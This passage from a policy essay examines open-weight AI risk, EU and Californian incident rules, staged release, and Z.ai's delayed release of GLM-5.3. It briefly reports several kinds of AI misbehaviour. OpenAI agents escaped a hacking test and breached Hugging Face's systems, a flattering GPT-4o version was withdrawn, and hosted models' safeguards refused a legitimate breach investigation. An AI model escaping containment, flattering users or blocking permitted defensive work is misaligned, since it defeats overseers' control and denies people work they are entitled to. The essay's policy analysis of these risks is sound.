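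That sets a high standard for evidence. Kapoor and colleagues had examined seven kinds of misuse earlier in 2024 and found that most studies did not clearly measure the marginal risk. Even fully tracing an attack isn't enough to measure it, because someone also has to work out what the attacker would have done without the model. We would expect such evidence to be scarce if the marginal risk were small, but also if few people had tried to measure it.

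If NTIA's thresholds depended on known incidents, the government would usually act late. If it waited for three traced cases and *q* were 0.01, it would respond after the same 30 months and 300 dangerous uses as in the earlier example, and by then anyone who wanted the weights would have them. Counting misuse of an open-weight model can't warn the government before release, because that misuse can't begin until the model is public.

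NTIA recognised much of this, warning that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released the models. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. Its main answer was to watch closed models, whose abilities usually reach open-weight models later. This delay is the preparation window, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". It argued that restrictions work best before any open-weight model has the ability.

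Testing closed models is a much more reliable part of the plan because it doesn't depend on anyone catching a criminal. Providers can also find evidence of real misuse in their usage logs months before an equivalent open-weight model is released. CAISI already does some of what NTIA proposed by comparing Z.ai's models with American ones.

The preparation window does not protect against an ability that appears first in an open-weight model, or one that testers also missed in the closed model. Z.ai reports that its GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, so an open-weight model can lead on a particular skill even if it trails overall. NTIA also recommended testing some open models before release and supporting outside research, which would help in these cases by raising *r*.

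A serious objection to giving silence so little weight is that if a lack of incidents can never count in a model's favour, a government could restrict any model indefinitely over harm that nobody can find. NTIA also worried that a ban would prevent researchers from collecting the evidence needed to judge open models. But a developer can still clear its model by letting outsiders test it with its refusals removed and good agent software attached. A threshold based on such tests could work in the model's favour, whereas one based on incidents mostly measures how good the investigators are.

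### Predictions about the first AI-enabled attack

Making specific predictions in advance is another way to avoid arguing over what silence means. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and their co-authors end with nine predictions, which they describe as falsifiable, about how the first such attack may happen.

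A prediction about how an event will happen can be proved wrong only after the event happens. Ten years without an attack would not contradict a prediction that the first attacker will use a particular kind of model, unless the prediction also gave a date. Those ten years would instead be evidence about how likely such attacks are.

After a major terrorist attack, investigators would probably have better evidence than they do in most hacking cases. Such an attack is hard to miss, and police usually put great effort into identifying the people responsible and seizing their computers. A cyberattack from abroad might leave police with no suspect and no computer to examine, so a prediction about that kind of attack could remain unresolved for years.

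The public may learn little for a long time, even after an arrest. In late August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI to plan it. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, noted in October that details of the case were still secret. Checking a prediction about the type of model involved would require knowing which model he had used and what output it gave him.

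It may also be unclear which attack was the first. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), by one of the Belfer co-authors, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and in its daily operations. Whether any of its attacks counts as "major" and "AI-enabled" depends on how much damage it caused and how much the AI contributed. Most people would probably say that AI had enabled a bombing if a model corrected the bomb's design, but probably not if the group only used a chatbot to translate messages beforehand.

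The first AI-enabled attack that investigators recognise may not be the first that occurred. Suppose attackers are equally likely to use a hosted model or an open-weight one, and investigators establish the model's role in 90% of hosted cases but only 30% of open-weight cases. The first recognised attack will then involve a hosted model 75% of the time. A prediction that the first attacker would use an open-weight model would have a 50% chance of being true, but only a 25% chance of appearing true when the first recognised case became public.

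## How late discovery delays correction

OpenAI was able to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone at once, but a developer can't change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button". Other responses are still possible, and delay weakens some of them much more than others.

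### Responses that remain after publication

| Response | Effect on copies already downloaded | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning users and likely victims | None | People stay unprepared for longer, but a late warning still helps |
| Removing the file from download sites | None | More people already have it |
| Publishing a safer successor | None, unless the owner switches | More products depend on the old model |
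| Patching software and strengthening other defences | None, but the copies become less useful for attacks | Attackers have longer to use the weaknesses |
| Changing the next release | None | Little at first, but everything once the next release is out |

Removing the weights is the correction that loses its value fastest. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face at one point showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, or nearly 96,000 a week. Many of these were probably automated or repeated, but every week still adds copies that removal can't reach. The page also listed 37 quantised versions, which take up less memory. KIberblick reports that Unsloth offered quantised versions from the day Z.ai published the weights. If Z.ai took down its file, the other versions would stay online until someone removed them too. The full model takes up about 1.5 terabytes, but one of Unsloth's versions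 just fits on a desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000.

Releasing a safer successor helps only if people want to switch to it. Someone who uses the old model for attacks has no reason to switch, and companies that built products on it have to test the new one first. The successor may also be more dangerous. GLM-5.3 replaced GLM-5.2 as Z.ai's best coding model, but it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores for writing exploits.

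Patching keeps more of its value because it works whichever model an attacker uses. Mozilla's fix for the unpublished flaw that Epoch AI had found with GLM-5.3 protected anyone who installed it, though it couldn't undo any earlier attacks. A public warning about a model also tells attackers which one to download, so evaluators have a reason to tell software makers first, as Epoch AI did.

A finding can improve the next release only if it comes early enough. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 37 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which left some time for the findings to influence the new model's tests. Z.ai published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, though there is no evidence that CAISI's work was the reason. The Japanese institute's October results on GLM-5.2 came too late to influence GLM-5.3.

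A capability discovered late can also be present in more than one model. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai produced all of the improvement through further training. If testers missed a capability that the base model already had, GLM-5.3 and other people's derivatives probably inherited it.

### The preparation window

The preparation window opens when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability. Defenders can use this time to respond before an open-weight model has the same ability.

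Suppose a closed model shows a new hacking ability on 1 April. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as UK AISI estimated in July, an open-weight model should have the ability between 1 August and 1 November. Testers can estimate this lag only after an open-weight model has caught up with an earlier closed one. If one that has caught up is also released on 1 April, and testers take a month to recognise this, defenders who wait for the estimate start preparing on 1 May. They then have three to six months instead of four to seven.

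In 2026, the time defenders had to prepare depended on which evidence they acted on. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed large improvements in hacking in April, and international warnings followed. Defenders who started work then had about four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Those who waited for the American and British results on GLM-5.2 in mid-July had about six weeks. Anyone who waited for CAISI to confirm GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September started nearly three weeks after attackers could download the model.

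An early warning helps even people who can't use the closed model. Few organisations had access to Mythos Preview, but any organisation could install updates faster and disconnect systems it no longer needed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and to use AI in their defences.

The window has also shortened, because the lag has fallen from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. Suppose a hospital needs five and a half months to replace an old computer system and starts when the closed model comes out. It would finish in time with the 2025 lag, but might not with the shorter one. These estimates cover only hacking, and UK AISI warns against applying them to other abilities. Protection against a biological weapon could take much longer to prepare than a software update.

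### Who has to look for problems

If testers also missed an ability in closed models, someone has to find it in the open-weight model, whose developer can't see most of its use.

Drawing on work by the non-profit Partnership on AI, Tse and colleagues divide responsibility among the original developer, people who adapt the model, companies that host it and companies that build products on it. None of them can monitor copies that people run privately. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies a released model to cause harm.

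The European Union's AI Act makes developers responsible for some of this work. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. These rules cover both open-weight and hosted models.

The Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to keep monitoring a model after release. The suggested methods include anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of code repositories, known malware and public forums, none of which needs usage logs. Developers must also review sources such as police reports, news coverage, research papers and incident databases, and make it easier for users and people who modify the model to report incidents.

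The Code also requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An open-weight developer can provide access by publishing the weights, but evaluators then have to remove the model's refusals themselves unless the developer also shares a version without them.

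California passed a comparable law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers must publish a report on a new frontier model before they release it and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. As enacted, the law counts these as harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The table gives the deadlines for a first report. The Californian ones come from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*

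| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent threat to the public | 24 hours |

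The EU deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to require a report. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. Neither law gives developers of open-weight models more time, but these developers will often learn of an incident much later, or never. For example, Acronis published its summary of the attacks on Taiwan's emergency services about seven months after they began. The summary didn't name the original models, so no developer could tell from it whether to file a report.

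Tight reporting deadlines do little to shorten the longest part of the delay, which is the time before the first known case surfaces. If that takes ten months, reporting the case at once instead of after five days makes little difference. The EU report must also describe the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them, as far as the developer knows. A hosted provider can look these up in its logs, but an open-weight developer usually has to rely on whatever investigators recovered.

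Both sets of incident rules are about harm, so a researcher who finds a missed capability before anyone misuses it usually has no incident to report. The EU Code separately requires developers to send the EU's AI Office an updated safety report when they have good reason to doubt their earlier conclusion that the risks were acceptable. A new testing method that reveals much greater ability could be such a reason. The developer has to send the update within a "reasonable" time, which is much less definite than a five-day deadline.

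SB 53 also gives the public a way to report critical safety incidents (California Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Models*). This could be especially useful for open-weight models, because outsiders are more likely than the developer to notice a problem. The state must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These may show that a kind of incident is becoming more common, but users of a particular model may not learn that the model was involved.

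The EU duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission issued a standard form for incident reports in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that the Commission could enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, including by ordering recalls. A recall order could make a developer stop distributing an open-weight model, and large download sites might remove it in response, but the Commission has no practical way to recall private copies. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code's approach to open-weight models therefore relies more on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users.

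Some capable open-weight models may fall outside the strictest rules. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation at six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the newsletter The Batch, reports that GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters per token, so by this rule it would pass the AI Act's threshold only after about 42 trillion tokens. Z.ai hasn't disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, and the rule leaves out some of the computation used in the later training that improved its hacking ability.

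### Watching a model before publishing it

In a staged release, a developer offers limited or hosted access first and publishes the weights later. During the hosted stage, the developer has usage logs and can still change the model or decide to keep the weights private. The EU Code lists staged release as a possible safeguard. Tse and colleagues recommend it for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra protection.

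The logs may still miss a rare capability. Suppose one session in 10 million shows it, the developer logs 5 million sessions, and its staff or classifiers recognise half of the sessions that show it. The expected number of sightings is

*5,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 0.5 = 0.25*

and the chance of at least one is

*1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%*

The developer would therefore see nothing 78% of the time, even if the model had the capability. If the developer initially put the chance that the capability existed at 50%, a stage without sightings should lower that estimate only to about 44%. Perfect recognition would raise the chance of a sighting from 22% to 39%. At the original recognition rate, the developer would need to log about 60 million sessions for a 95% chance of a sighting. If the first 5 million took two weeks, that would take nearly six months.

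This calculation also assumes that people use the hosted model the same way they will use the weights. Malicious users who know that the weights are coming can wait for them, and an announced release date makes waiting easier. If all the sessions that would show the capability come from malicious users, and four in five of those users wait, the chance of observing it falls from 22% to about 5%.

Developers can learn more from the hosted stage by inviting people to test the model. If a well-designed test brings out the capability once in 100 attempts, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks when the American and British institutes tested it before its weights came out, while the best closed models averaged 20 tasks with their safeguards off. Such a clear comparison would have been hard to make from ordinary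 usage logs.

Hosted tests can't show what happens when someone trains the model further. To find out, the developer has to run its own modification tests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or give trusted testers the weights in advance. Tse and colleagues suggest giving auditors full access before release, then releasing the model in stages to larger groups.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Axios reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but wrote in the model card that its hacking ability developed "faster than we expected". According to The Batch, Z.ai had not planned for the model to improve as much as it did at writing exploits.

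Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia later wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral judge of Z.ai's safety record.

Before the weights came out, subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model from $18 a month, and developers could call it through the API. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive exploit features for its vetted security partners. It could therefore observe two quite different groups, but it had only two weeks to learn from either.

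What Z.ai changed is much less clear. The company said it had added safeguards that rejected malicious requests but still allowed legitimate security testing. KIberblick concluded that outsiders couldn't judge what the two weeks had achieved. Irregular and Epoch AI later met no refusals, so any improvement in refusals probably did little to stop determined attackers.

Z.ai kept one control after publication, through the licence. A company that offers the model as a service and has revenue of more than $10 billion over 12 months must pass a Z.ai safety review before any commercial use. This may influence the largest cloud companies, which have lawyers and want to protect their reputations, but it doesn't affect someone running the model privately. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash came out a day earlier under a standard licence without that condition. Z.ai had already offered it through OpenRouter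 and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha, so the company had some opportunity to learn from hosted use before publishing the weights.

The delay may have helped most by giving software makers time to fix flaws. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. baeke.info (2026) reports that Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, as researchers often do while software makers prepare fixes. Some of those may already have had fixes, but if none did, maintainers would have needed to fix about 170 a day to finish before the weights came out. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could then use the same model to look for the remaining flaws.

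### What waiting costs defenders

Holding back weights also slows people who want to use them for defence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate the breach after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. Investigators often have to examine real attack code, and a hosted model's filters can easily misclassify this as preparing an attack. An open-weight model also lets investigators keep evidence and private code on their own machines.

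Cost also matters to defenders, especially volunteers who maintain widely used software. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 about $15 on hacking tasks that both could solve reliably. The low price also helps attackers, who need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to check the whole program.

If a missed capability appears only after someone modifies the model, each week that publication is delayed also delays its discovery by outside researchers. This does less harm than the same delay after publication, because nobody can misuse the weights while they are private.

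Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but attackers do gain something from open weights that they can't get from a well-monitored service. KIberblick is less alarmed, because someone who can afford the hardware could also have paid for a hosted model, but it accepts that no provider can block the user of a private copy. This helps attackers who would otherwise be banned for their requests, and defenders whose legitimate requests a filter keeps rejecting.

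Hosted access can give defenders some of a model's benefits before its weights are public. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects with a GLM model if their maintainers asked, so maintainers would need neither expensive hardware nor a copy of the weights. The offer is less useful to a company that can't share its code, or to a maintainer who doesn't know the programme exists.

How long a release should be delayed depends on how quickly defenders can use the time. Z.ai chose a fixed two-week delay, but it could have waited until maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws its model had found. It would still have needed a deadline, because some projects no longer have maintainers. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and a similar limit would have moved GLM-5.3's release from late August to mid-November.
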